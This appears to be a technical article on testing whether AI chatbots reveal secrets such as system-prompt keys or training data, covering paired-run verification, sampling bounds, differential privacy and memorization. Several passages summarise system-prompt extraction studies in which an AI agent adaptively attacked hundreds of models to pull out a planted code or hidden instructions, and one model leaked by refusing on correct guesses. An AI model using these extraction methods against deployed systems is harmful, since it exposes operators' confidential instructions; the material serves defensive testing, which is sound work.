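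A larger region also leaves more neurons with uncertain signs. Fukuda and colleagues measured this by changing how many of an image's pixels could vary. On average, 17 of 2,068 neurons had an uncertain sign when an eighth of the pixels could vary, and 406 did when all of them could. Simple splitting would need up to 131,072 cases for 17 neurons and about 10¹²² for 406. SABRE avoids most of that work, but it still solved only 24 of 45 problems when all the pixels could vary, down from 41 when an eighth could.

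The public input makes verification even harder, because a proof for the shop has to cover everything a customer might type. Most neurons could therefore take a wide range of values even with the key held fixed. Tracking the differences between the copies helps as long as those differences stay small. Once the key has changed many neurons by large amounts, the verifier has to analyze what are nearly two unrelated networks.

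Keys with the same number of characters can also have different numbers of tokens. The text after the key then starts at a different position in each copy, so a neuron in one copy no longer matches its counterpart in the other. The shop can avoid this by choosing only keys with the same number of tokens. That would be much harder if the secret were the discount rule, which could be one sentence or a whole page.

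### Worst-case difficulty

Ordinary single-run verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Vorobyov and Ilyushin trace to the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. Roughly, this means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could always find one quickly would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition can be satisfied in any of three ways.

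Checking secrecy with two copies is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT puzzles, which ask whether some list of true and false values meets a set of conditions. For any such puzzle, a network can read its key as a list of values and output 1 if they meet every condition and 0 otherwise. At least one key gives 0, because values that break a condition are easy to find. The network therefore leaks information about its key exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that quickly gave the right verdict on every such network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

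Until recently, many researchers also assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026) with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. Arguments that relied on this hypothesis to show that network verification must take exponential time in the worst case no longer hold.

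The NP-completeness result is unaffected, and it is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem has a fast general solution. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially can still be too slow to use. For example, one that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 variables. Translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle also adds variables for every multiplication and addition, possibly so many that even an algorithm like this one would be slower than splitting on the original neurons.

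A particular network may also be easier to verify than the worst case. The general problem is NP-complete, but the tools settled 319 of the SABRE problems within their time limits. A developer might be able to train a chatbot to make the proof easier.

### Rounding errors

Many of these proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Rounding can leak a secret, as the first tiny network above shows. In exact arithmetic, (q + k) − k is always q. In the common 32-bit format, if q is 0.1 and k is 0, the result is about 0.1000000015. If k is 1, it is about 0.1000000238, because adding 1 forces the computer to drop some of q's last digits. An observer who sees enough digits can tell the two secrets apart, even with a correct proof that the exact network doesn't leak.

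Manino and colleagues describe a similar failure. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), should never decrease as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They explain that in larger networks such errors can be big enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce.

One remedy is to verify the program code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent and a wrong one on 3 percent, leaving most of the examples undecided. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Another remedy is to prove a bound that leaves room for rounding errors, but the proof has to account for the order in which the server's hardware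 adds numbers.

### Checking part of the problem

An analyst can also work with the probabilities a network produces instead of its internal calculations. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with a tool called LLMChecker, which runs a language model on one prompt and builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until either their combined probability or their number reaches a chosen limit. It merges the rest into a single branch, which it does not extend. A second program then calculates the exact probability that the retained part of the tree contains text with some property, such as biased wording.

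Because LLMChecker only needs to run the network, it works with models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which are far too large for bound propagation. Its main limit is the size of the tree. Keeping three tokens per step gives 59,049 texts after 10 steps and about 3.5 billion after 20. The tree also covers less of the total probability as it gets deeper. Gemma's three most likely tokens had a combined probability of 90 percent on average, and if every step keeps that much, the tree covers only 35 percent after 10 tokens and 12 percent after 20.

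To look for a leak, the shop could build one tree for each of two keys. If a complete answer has probability 0.5 in one tree and 0.6 in the other, its probability depends on the key. If the trees match, the keys might still make a difference in the merged branches. The comparison also covers only one prompt and one pair of keys.

Another option is to replace the network with a finite automaton, a machine that has a limited number of states and moves between them as it reads tokens. Self-composition is easy for such a machine. If it has 1,000 states, the two copies have a million possible pairs, and a computer can examine every reachable pair. Obtaining an automaton that behaves like the network is hard. One extracted from test runs might match the network on every tested text but differ on the one message that makes the network print its key. To transfer the proof to the network, the analyst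 would have to prove that the automaton and the network agree on every allowed context, which again requires verifying the full network.

Developers could also build transformers that are easier to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention an exact verification method for transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax in their attention layers. Sparsemax also produces weights that add up to 1, but it gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly 0. With two tokens, the lower-scoring one gets 0 once the scores differ by at least 1. Softmax would give that token 27 percent at a difference of 1 and about 0.005 percent at a difference of 10.

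An exact zero would help protect a key. If a verifier could show that the key's tokens always score too low to receive any weight, both copies would process the rest of the text identically, leaving no small difference to grow in later layers. The proof would have to cover every attention layer and every possible conversation. It also wouldn't carry over to existing chatbots that use softmax, so the shop would need a model trained with sparsemax from the start.

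## What does running a deployed model twice show?

No verifier can yet handle a network as large as the shop's chatbot, but the shop can still run the chatbot. In a paired run, a tester sends the same query to two executions of the model that hold different secrets and compares the outputs. This applies self-composition to one query and one pair of secrets at a time. It works on a model of any size, and the tester only needs to be able to change the system prompt, not see the weights.

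### Setting up the comparison

The tester generates two random keys, A and B, and writes two system prompts that differ only in the key. The tester then chooses a query, which can be one message or a script for a whole conversation, and sends it a set number of times under each key. Every run should start a new conversation, because notes saved from an earlier run could carry key A into the answers for key B. It also helps to alternate between the keys, so that if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects both samples about equally and the tester won't mistake its effect for a leak.

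The tester's one advantage over a customer is knowing both keys. A message containing the first half of key A is still a fair query, because noninterference covers everything a customer could type, including lucky guesses.

If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same context, one run under each key is enough, and a single differing word between the two answers refutes noninterference. But the tester should first compare repeated runs under key A, since small numerical differences on the server can change the output even when the prompt is identical. If those runs sometimes differ, a difference between A and B proves nothing until the tester knows how often outputs differ under the same key and how often they differ between keys.

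When the chatbot picks its words at random, whole answers rarely repeat, so the tester has to compare a feature that does, such as whether the chatbot refused, whether the reply contains the key, or how long the reply is. This misses any leak that affects only other features. A more general approach is to train a classifier to guess which key produced an answer and then test it on fresh answers. No classifier can be right more than ½ + d/2 of the time, where d is the total variation distance, so a true success rate of 55 percent means that d is at least 0.1. A classifier that does no better than chance is weak evidence of secrecy, because it may just be a poor classifier.

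### How many runs?

Suppose the tester compares refusal rates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a number of independent runs that is enough to estimate a rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that the error is larger:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Ahmadian and Torfah use this formula in SVHyper, their tool for checking hyperproperties by sampling. To estimate the difference between two rates, the tool gives each rate half of the permitted error and a quarter of the permitted risk. With a permitted error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, each secret needs ln(160)/(2 × 0.025²), or 4,061 runs. Because the formula squares the error, reducing the permitted error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

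| Tolerance | Runs for both secrets together | Time at one reply per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,032 | 34 minutes |
| 0.05 | 8,122 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.01 | 203,008 | 2.3 days |
| 0.001 | 20.3 million | 235 days |

If a key shifts the probability of "Sorry" by one in a million, measuring the shift this way would take about 10 trillion runs under each key.

A leak takes far fewer runs to find when the output that reveals it is impossible under one of the keys. If the chatbot prints key A in 1 percent of its runs with key A, and never prints it with key B, 300 runs with key A give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

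A tester who tries 1,000 queries and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each should expect up to 50 false alarms. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the tester can divide that 5 percent among the queries. This changes ln(160) to ln(160,000), which makes each query's test only about 2.4 times as long. A simpler remedy is to repeat any suspicious query with new keys and fresh samples.

### What sampling found in small programs

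Ahmadian and Torfah tested SVHyper on circuits, simulations and small programs, not on language models. In one test of probabilistic noninterference, a secret input affected the running times of a program's ten threads (parts that run at the same time), which in turn affected the public result. With 8,122 samples and a tolerance of 0.05, the tool estimated that changing the secret shifted the probability of one result by 0.118. With 203,008 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, the estimate was 0.111. Both estimates are far above their tolerances, so the program leaks information about the secret.

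Estimates near the tolerance are harder to interpret. For a chat server whose login time depends on its secret key, the tool reported differences of 0.173, 0.248 and 0.011 at three time limits, with a tolerance of 0.01. It counted all three as violations. But the last estimate could be wrong by 0.01, so the true difference at that limit might be only 0.001.

For properties that are either true or false of each pair of runs, SVHyper uses a different stopping rule. It stops at the first pair that violates the property, since one violation proves that the property doesn't always hold. If it finds no violation, it stops once it has seen enough pairs to make a violation rate above the tolerance sufficiently unlikely. With a tolerance of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, 59 pairs in a row without a violation would be enough for a simple property, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

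This rule can approve a system that leaks. One test checked whether a controller for a standard data bus reveals which device it is addressing. The controller does so by design, and an exhaustive checker called MCHyper finds the violation. SVHyper took 90,000 samples with a tolerance of 5 percent, found no violation and reported that the controller does not reveal the device. This result is consistent with SVHyper's guarantee, which covers only violations that are common enough.

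SVHyper can also estimate a worst case over many inputs. It samples inputs, fits a curve to the most extreme results and extrapolates to the maximum. On a simulated login system with 10,000 possible passwords, it estimated that an attacker's best single guess would succeed 18.8 percent of the time, and the true figure was 18.5 percent. The extrapolation assumes that extreme results follow a regular pattern. A chatbot that prints its key only after one particular phrase breaks that assumption, because a sample of ordinary messages gives no information about what the phrase does.

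The number of samples needed also grows quickly. In a simulation of a chip's power consumption, it rose from about 640,000 for 4-bit registers to 341 million for 16-bit registers. The larger simulation took 23 minutes, but a chatbot giving one reply per second would need almost 11 years to produce that many samples.

### No leaks in 1,000 trials

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 messages at random from its customer logs, sends each to the chatbot in a new conversation, and never sees the key in a reply. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the test would usually find no leaks if p were small enough.

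The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, turns this into a limit. For 95 percent confidence, it leaves a 2.5 percent risk of error at each end of the range. With no leaks, the upper end is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 2.5 percent chance:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 1,000 trials, this upper limit is about 0.37 percent, so the shop's result is compatible with roughly 3,700 leaks per million similar queries. To lower the limit to one leak per million, the shop would need about 3.7 million trials without a leak. If it had seen one leak in the 1,000 trials, the range would be 0.0025 to 0.56 percent.

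The calculation requires independent trials. If the shop had sent ten different messages 100 times each, it would also have 1,000 clean replies, but they would be weak evidence about other messages. In the extreme case, each message either always triggers a leak or never does, so the shop has effectively run only ten trials and the upper limit is 31 percent.

Noninterference is a claim about every message, but even a perfectly independent sample is evidence only about messages drawn in the same way. A test that finds no leak can't establish for certain that an untested message is safe. Suppose a particular sequence of three tokens makes the chatbot print its key. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, so a million random ones have about a one in a billion chance of including it. But a customer who learns the sequence can get the key every time.

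### Bounds for a single prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to harmful answers. They fix one prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a reply that a separate program classifies as harmful. They also calculate a second kind of bound that doesn't depend on chance.

Like LLMChecker, the method explores a tree of possible replies with known probabilities. It uses the network's hidden states to estimate which branches are likely to lead to harmful replies, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, because the search may miss some. The bound is still valid if these estimates are bad, but it is less useful.

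On one prompt, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave a range of 0 to 5.2 percent. The true probability could be anywhere between the search's lower limit and sampling's upper limit, which is more than 100,000 times higher.

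The lower bound is certain, provided that the judging program is right about which replies are harmful. The upper bound, the one that would reassure an operator, holds only with 95 percent confidence. Making it certain would require adding up the probabilities of harmless replies until they accounted for nearly all of the total, and the tree of possible replies is far too large for that. Both bounds apply only to the chosen prompt, and Nazeri and colleagues leave extending them to a range of prompts for future work.

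For the shop, the judging program could search the reply for the key. If the shop runs the model itself, it can also calculate the probability of one particular reply under key A and under key B. These two calculations could reveal a difference that would take trillions of sampled runs to measure, as long as the difference is larger than the server's rounding errors. A customer who sees only text can't do this, and neither can a shop whose provider hides the probabilities.

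### When the queries are chosen to succeed

Limits based on sampling assume that the messages come from a fixed source, but an attacker reads each reply and changes the next attempt. The experiment by Serpa and colleagues, in which an AI agent tried to extract a random 16-character code from 363 models, shows how much this adaptation matters.

The agent worked in rounds, each targeting only the models that had not yet revealed the code. The first round used a prepared set of techniques and got the code from 234 models. Another 112 passed, and 17 couldn't be tested. The agent then tried techniques derived from published research, two of which worked on one model each. Next it worked unattended for about five and a half hours, inventing and adjusting its own attempts, and got the code from another 59 models. A final round with human guidance succeeded on one more. In all, 62 of the 112 models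 that passed the first round later failed.

That last round was also the least productive, yielding one success in about 2,700 conversations with 68 models, including some that the agent had already beaten or that came out later. These numbers don't justify using the Clopper-Pearson formula to report a leak rate below 1 percent, because the attempts weren't independent draws from a fixed source, and the next idea might work on many of the remaining models at once. The 50 models that didn't reveal the code include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 did.

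Serpa and colleagues counted a leak only when software found the exact code in a reply, so they missed partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks. By this criterion, 296 models, or 82 percent of the catalogue, revealed the code at least once. The study didn't repeat each technique on each model, so this figure doesn't show how often the techniques worked on a given model.

A paired test would have caught all 296 leaks if the tester had used the winning queries, because the same query would have produced a different reply with a different code in the system prompt. The number of runs needed depends on how often the query works. If it succeeds one time in 20, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed. With ordinary customer questions, the test would probably have found few of these leaks or none. Testers still need someone to come up with the queries, so the natural approach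 is to take them from attackers and run each one with several different codes.

### A leak without a captured code

One experiment by Serpa and colleagues comes close to a paired test. They asked three models to repeat a list of random three-character strings. In some runs, the list also included the first three characters of the secret code. Each model received each version of the list 20 times.

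| Model | Refusals, no fragment | Refusals, exact fragment | Refusals, fragment in lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Chance is unlikely to explain MiMo's eight refusals or DeepSeek's ten. If the fragment had no effect on MiMo, its refusals would be equally likely to fall on any eight of the 40 runs that had either the exact fragment or no fragment. All eight would fall in the same group only about once in 300 times, and DeepSeek's ten would do so about once in 2,300. MiMo's three refusals for the lower-case version are weaker evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. Gemini's lack of refusals is still consistent with a refusal rate of up to 17 percent.

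Some of MiMo's replies revealed which string was the match, because MiMo repeated every other string and explained that the omitted one overlapped with confidential information.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is one of the 50 models that never revealed the full code. It passes the exact-match criterion but violates noninterference, because its answers depend on whether a guess is right. The experiment changed the message and kept the code the same, whereas a true paired test changes the code and keeps the message the same. Since all the strings were random, the tester could just as well put three characters of key A in the message and run it under both keys. A message without a fragment of either key would not have exposed the leak, so the tester needs to know the keys.

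The leak is hard to exploit because a customer doesn't know which of the 238,328 possible three-character strings of letters and digits to try. The agent used this and related methods in 342 conversations with 12 models and never recovered a complete code.

### Prompts recovered from 41 models

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 100 percent, but on a different measure. Its AI agent questioned 41 commercial models about their instructions, with up to 20 attempts for each. The agent chose from 28 hand-written strategies, favouring those that had worked while still trying others. The results describe the models as they were in January 2026.

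The researchers hadn't planted a secret in these models, so they had no text to search for and instead compared the agent's attempts with each other. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two answers with similar meanings received a similarity score close to 1. The researchers calculated one score for answers obtained by the same strategy and another for answers obtained by different strategies, and counted an extraction as successful if the two scores averaged at least 0.7.

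All 41 models passed, but the pass rate falls to 73 percent at a threshold of 0.8 and to 46 percent at 0.85. By the researchers' own grading, only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, supplied the actual text of a prompt, while 12 described detailed rules and the other 28 gave a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm.

Agreement between a model's answers doesn't establish that they are true. The model may be repeating what it learned during training about how assistants usually describe themselves, rather than something it read in a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, whichever strategy the agent used.

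Zheng and colleagues checked some of their results against outside evidence. Their version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity with the text that its developer, xAI, had published. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, their version of one component's prompt scored 0.94 against a copy that others had obtained by taking apart the software. These checks are good evidence for the results on those two products.

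The researchers also ran four models with system prompts they had written themselves. The recovered text scored 0.72 on average when the prompt contained no instruction to keep it secret, 0.68 with a short instruction and 0.59 with a long description of known attacks. These scores are a flawed measure of accuracy because the researchers built the prompts from what the models had said about themselves in the earlier experiment. A model with no system prompt might have given much the same description and also scored high.

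A paired test would separate the two explanations. The tester would ask the same questions under two clearly different prompts, perhaps each with an invented rule, and again with no prompt. If the model's description changes to match the prompt, the prompt is leaking, but if the description stays the same, it came from training. Zheng and colleagues report no control without a system prompt. Only a company that controls the hidden prompt could run the full comparison on the 41 commercial models, because an outside customer can't remove that prompt.

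Such a test would very likely have confirmed the Grok leak, since the model reproduced its policy text and the markup around it. It might well have shown no difference for the 28 vague descriptions.

### Testing whether a particular prompt is in use

An observer can use the paired test in reverse, to check a guess about a hidden prompt. Suppose the shop suspects that a rival has copied its system prompt. The shop can't read the rival's prompt, but it can send the same questions to the rival's chatbot and to a copy of the same model running its own prompt, then compare the answers. Unlike the reconstruction methods described earlier, this test only has to check one candidate prompt.

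A permutation test is one way to compare the two sets of answers. The shop scores the similarity of every pair of answers and calculates how much more alike the answers are within each set than between the sets. It then shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates this gap, thousands of times. If hardly any shuffle produces a gap as large as the real one, the two chatbots behave differently.

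If the rival's chatbot answers differently from the shop's, the rival may be using another prompt, a newer version of the model or a different randomness setting. Matching answers are even weaker evidence, because many prompts give the same answers to questions about opening hours. The shop should ask questions on which its prompt leads to unusual behaviour, such as how the chatbot responds to a customer who threatens to cancel. It should also collect a third set of answers using a similar prompt with a different discount rule. Copying becomes more plausible if the rival's answers match those from the shop's prompt and clearly differ from the third set.

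Customers can use the same idea to check a guess about a secret. MiMo refused 40 percent of lists that contained a correct fragment and none of the 20 that didn't. If those rates hold, a customer who sends ten lists containing a correct fragment has a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one refusal, and a refusal would confirm the guess.

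## Can two copies show that a model does not reveal its training data?

A paired run can test whether the chatbot reveals the shop's system prompt because the tester can change the key and restart the chatbot. This doesn't work for the customer's complaint letter, which contains a home address and ended up in the training text. Both copies use the same weights, which the letter helped to shape. Given the same question and random draws, the copies must give the same answer, so the chatbot passes the test even if it recites the address to anyone who asks.

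To vary the letter, the two copies have to start before training. Let D be the training dataset and z the random numbers that training uses, for example to set the starting weights. The weights are then Train(D, z), and the whole program is

answer = F(Train(D, z), s, q, r)

The analyst gives one copy the dataset D and the other a dataset D′ that differs in one record, and keeps everything else equal:

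{D and D′ differ in one record, z = z′, s = s′, q = q′, r = r′} P; P′ {a = a′}

P now includes the whole of training as well as the conversation.

### Why strict secrecy for every record rules out learning

A developer who wants to protect only this one letter can satisfy the triple by deleting it before training. But the developer doesn't know which of several billion records contain something private, so the natural policy is to protect every record, and no useful model can satisfy that policy.

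Suppose the triple holds for every record. Then replacing the first record in the dataset with a blank page leaves the model's answers unchanged, and so does replacing each of the others in turn. The answers are still the same when the dataset contains only blank pages, so the original model answers exactly as if it had trained on nothing. Comparing probabilities doesn't avoid this problem, because if each replacement leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, all of them together do too.

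Declassification worked for the shop's key because the key has a known place in the prompt, but secrets in training text aren't marked. The same street address can be private in a complaint letter and public on a company's contact page. The developer would like to release what many records have in common and protect what only one record contains. Differential privacy comes close to this by letting each replacement change the answers a little.

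### The definition of differential privacy

Let K be a program that makes random choices, such as training. K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set A of possible results,

Pr[K(D) is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) is in A] + δ

This is the ratio bound from the comparison of two keys, plus an allowance δ for rare failures. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits decreases as well as increases.

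With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without the letter had a one in a million chance of printing the address in reply to some question, a model trained with the letter would have a chance of at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. Ignoring δ, an observer who initially thought the letter was as likely to be in the training data as not could become at most 88 percent sure either way.

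The replacement argument still works, but its conclusion is now weak. Each replacement can multiply a probability by e^2, or about 7.4, so replacing 1,000 records can multiply it by e^2000, which is no restriction. The model can therefore learn a pattern that 1,000 records share.

*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) describes differential privacy as a quantitative 2-safety property, because it compares two runs of the same program and limits the distance between their output distributions.

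### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. For each example in a batch, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight to predict that example better. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in that direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and so a large effect on the weights.

Private training changes this step in two ways. It first clips, or shortens, any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. No single example can move the total by more than C, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. If the gradients of thousands of examples point in the same direction, their combined effect is much larger than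 the noise, so the model can still learn from those examples.

### Checking the proof with two copies

Barthe and colleagues check such arguments by running two copies of a program in lock-step. Suppose the program counts the letters that complain about late delivery and publishes the count with Laplace noise added. The noise takes a value v with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|v|). If two datasets differ in one letter, their counts differ by at most 1, so the probability density of any published number differs by a factor of at most e^ε.

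The method replaces the two noisy steps, one in each copy, with a single operation that gives both copies the same number and adds ε to a running cost c. What remains makes no random choices, so the analyst can use ordinary Hoare logic to prove

{D and D′ differ in one record, c = 0} P × P′ {x = x′, c ≤ ε}

where P × P′ is the lock-step program and x is the published number. It looks like the original triple for noninterference with a price attached. Barthe and colleagues proved that such a triple implies differential privacy for the original program. They used it on several published algorithms, including one that generates artificial datasets.

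Earlier methods also check differential privacy. Type systems such as Fuzz do so only with δ = 0. CertiPriv and EasyCrypt allow a positive δ but rely on a specialized logic for pairs of randomized programs.

The same reasoning explains why private training works. Suppose two training runs start a step with the same weights, and only one has the letter in its batch. Their clipped totals differ by at most C. Because of the noise, the analyst can treat both runs as ending the step with the same weights, provided she counts a small privacy loss. The next step then starts from equal weights, just as the two copies of the checksum program started each turn of their loop with equal values. At the end, the analyst adds up the privacy losses from all the steps.

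Clipping limits the letter's effect whatever the gradient is, so this argument doesn't require analyzing the inside of the network and is no harder to make for a billion weights than for ten. The two-copy verifiers for finished networks were hard to run on even fewer than 10,000 neurons because the analysis had to cover what each network does with its secret.

As published, though, the 2014 method covers programs whose randomness comes from two standard noise operations. Private training of language models normally uses Gaussian noise and randomly chosen batches, which need a different analysis. Someone also has to check that the training code clips every gradient, because a mistake there would invalidate the guarantee even though the mathematical proof would be unchanged.

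### What the guarantee covers

The proof applies to the training program, and the finished weights are only one of its possible results. Gaussian noise can in principle produce any weights, including weights that make the chatbot recite the address. Differential privacy guarantees that training with the letter doesn't make such a result much more likely. Nobody can confirm that this guarantee holds by inspecting the released weights, so users have to trust the developer's account of the training.

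In return, the guarantee covers everything anyone later does with the weights. Barthe and colleagues state this as the post-processing theorem. If K is private, so is any calculation that uses K's result without using the dataset again. Such calculations include answering one question or a million, training the model further on other data, and publishing the weights.

This is a big advantage over the policy for the shop's key, which has to limit the number of replies if each one leaks a little. With private training, all of the privacy loss happens before the first conversation. The guarantee fails only if the letter reaches the chatbot another way, for example if the shop also puts it in a database that the chatbot can search.

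### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, is a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open model trained that way at the time. No larger one seems to have appeared since. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used it as the evidence that differential privacy works at production scale.

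The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, so a single sequence could move the total by at most about 1.6 standard deviations. That change would be noticeable on its own, but the data had 13 trillion tokens, so any particular sequence had only about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in a given batch. An observer who doesn't know which batches contained the sequence learns much less.

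The simplest rule for combining steps is to add up their values of ε, which would limit each step to an ε of 0.00002. VaultGemma's developers used a numerical method that calculates the total more precisely and gives a smaller value for the same noise.

The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee is based on comparing a dataset that contains a given sequence with the same dataset with that sequence blanked out. A sequence is not the same as a document or a person. The developers cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also drew documents from higher-quality sources more often, so a document could appear up to seven times. Each repeat counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

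### Ten copies of the same letter

Suppose ten websites quote the complaint letter, and the copies end up in ten different sequences. To compare a model that saw the letter with one that didn't, the analyst has to remove all ten, one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of e², so together they can change it by

(e²)¹⁰ = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million

An address that the model would otherwise print once in a billion answers could then appear in almost half of its answers without violating the guarantee.

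The allowance for failures grows too, because each step multiplies the allowances from earlier steps by e^ε before adding its own. For k copies the total is

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

For VaultGemma, this comes to about 0.008 with ten copies, up from about one in nine billion with one copy. With 13 copies it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. A document that the developers sampled seven times has a ratio bound of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, even if nobody else quoted it.

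These are worst cases, and an analysis of how the noise affects a whole group of sequences might give smaller numbers. But models are also most likely to memorize repeated text. A developer can reduce the problem by removing duplicates before training or by treating all the text from one source as a single record. The second option requires more noise or more data, since there is more text to hide in each record. Neither option helps when ten people describe the same private event in their own words.

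### The cost in quality

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of about the same size. The table gives scores on three standard tests for both models and for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
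| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training is also harder to run. Google Research explains in its post announcing VaultGemma that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

The trivia result fits how the method works, because a fact that appears in only a few records looks just like a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) examined this by having models write encyclopedia articles and using software to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the Wikipedia articles supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 percent of Gemma 3 1B's. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large as VaultGemma but trained on the same mixture of data, also scored about 50 percent. The older GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although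 the articles didn't exist when it was trained. The software's judgments often differed from those of human checkers, so the gaps between models are more reliable than the exact scores.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries. Each fact appeared 1 to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or below, it learned none, including those that appeared 900 times in total.

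The guarantee allows the model to learn the fact perfectly, because the ratio bound for 60 copies and ε = 13 is e⁷⁸⁰. The noise prevented this anyway, probably because it overwhelmed the invented facts, which filled only 580 sentences per pass. VaultGemma trains on batches about 900 times as large as that whole collection, so it has a much better chance of learning common facts.

An alternative that takes less computation is to train a model in the ordinary way and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it (training it further) on sensitive data. Sinha's talk was about this approach. It protects the fine-tuning data, but VaultGemma's developers warn that it does not protect private text the model has already memorized.

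### Training again without the letter

Most deployed models have no such guarantee, so researchers have to measure how training on a record changed the model. The most direct way is to train the model again without the letter and compare the two. But training involves randomness, so two models can differ even if both were trained on the letter, and comparing one pair can't separate the letter's effect from this variation.

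Counterfactual memorization deals with the randomness by averaging over many models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the usual definition. Train models on random parts of the dataset, let L(f, x) measure how accurately a model f predicts a record x, and calculate

mem(x) = (average of L(f, x) over models trained with x) − (average of L(f, x) over models trained without x)

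If models that saw the letter give the correct address an average probability of 0.30 and models that didn't see it give an average of 0.001, the letter's score is 0.299. A famous quotation scores about 0 because every model can complete it from other sources.

Training many large models and averaging over them takes too much compute. *TRAP* (2026) instead splits the dataset in half and trains one model on each half with the same recipe. For any record in one half, the difference between the two models' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the record's effect. Errors would cancel out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far from the true effect.

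When a record has near-duplicates, its own score can understate the risk. If ten copies of the letter are in the dataset, removing one hardly changes the model, so each copy gets a low score. Yet *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that records with near-duplicates were on average five times more extractable than other records. A test of the letter therefore has to remove every copy, just as group privacy has to count every copy.

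### Canaries, membership inference and audits

A developer can avoid the problem of duplicates by planting canaries, which are made-up records that exist nowhere else. The developer might generate 1,000 sentences that each contain a random nine-digit number, toss a coin for each sentence, and add it to the training data only if the coin lands heads. After training, the excluded sentences show how much probability the model assigns to numbers that were not in its training data. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the included numbers, it must have learned them from the canaries.

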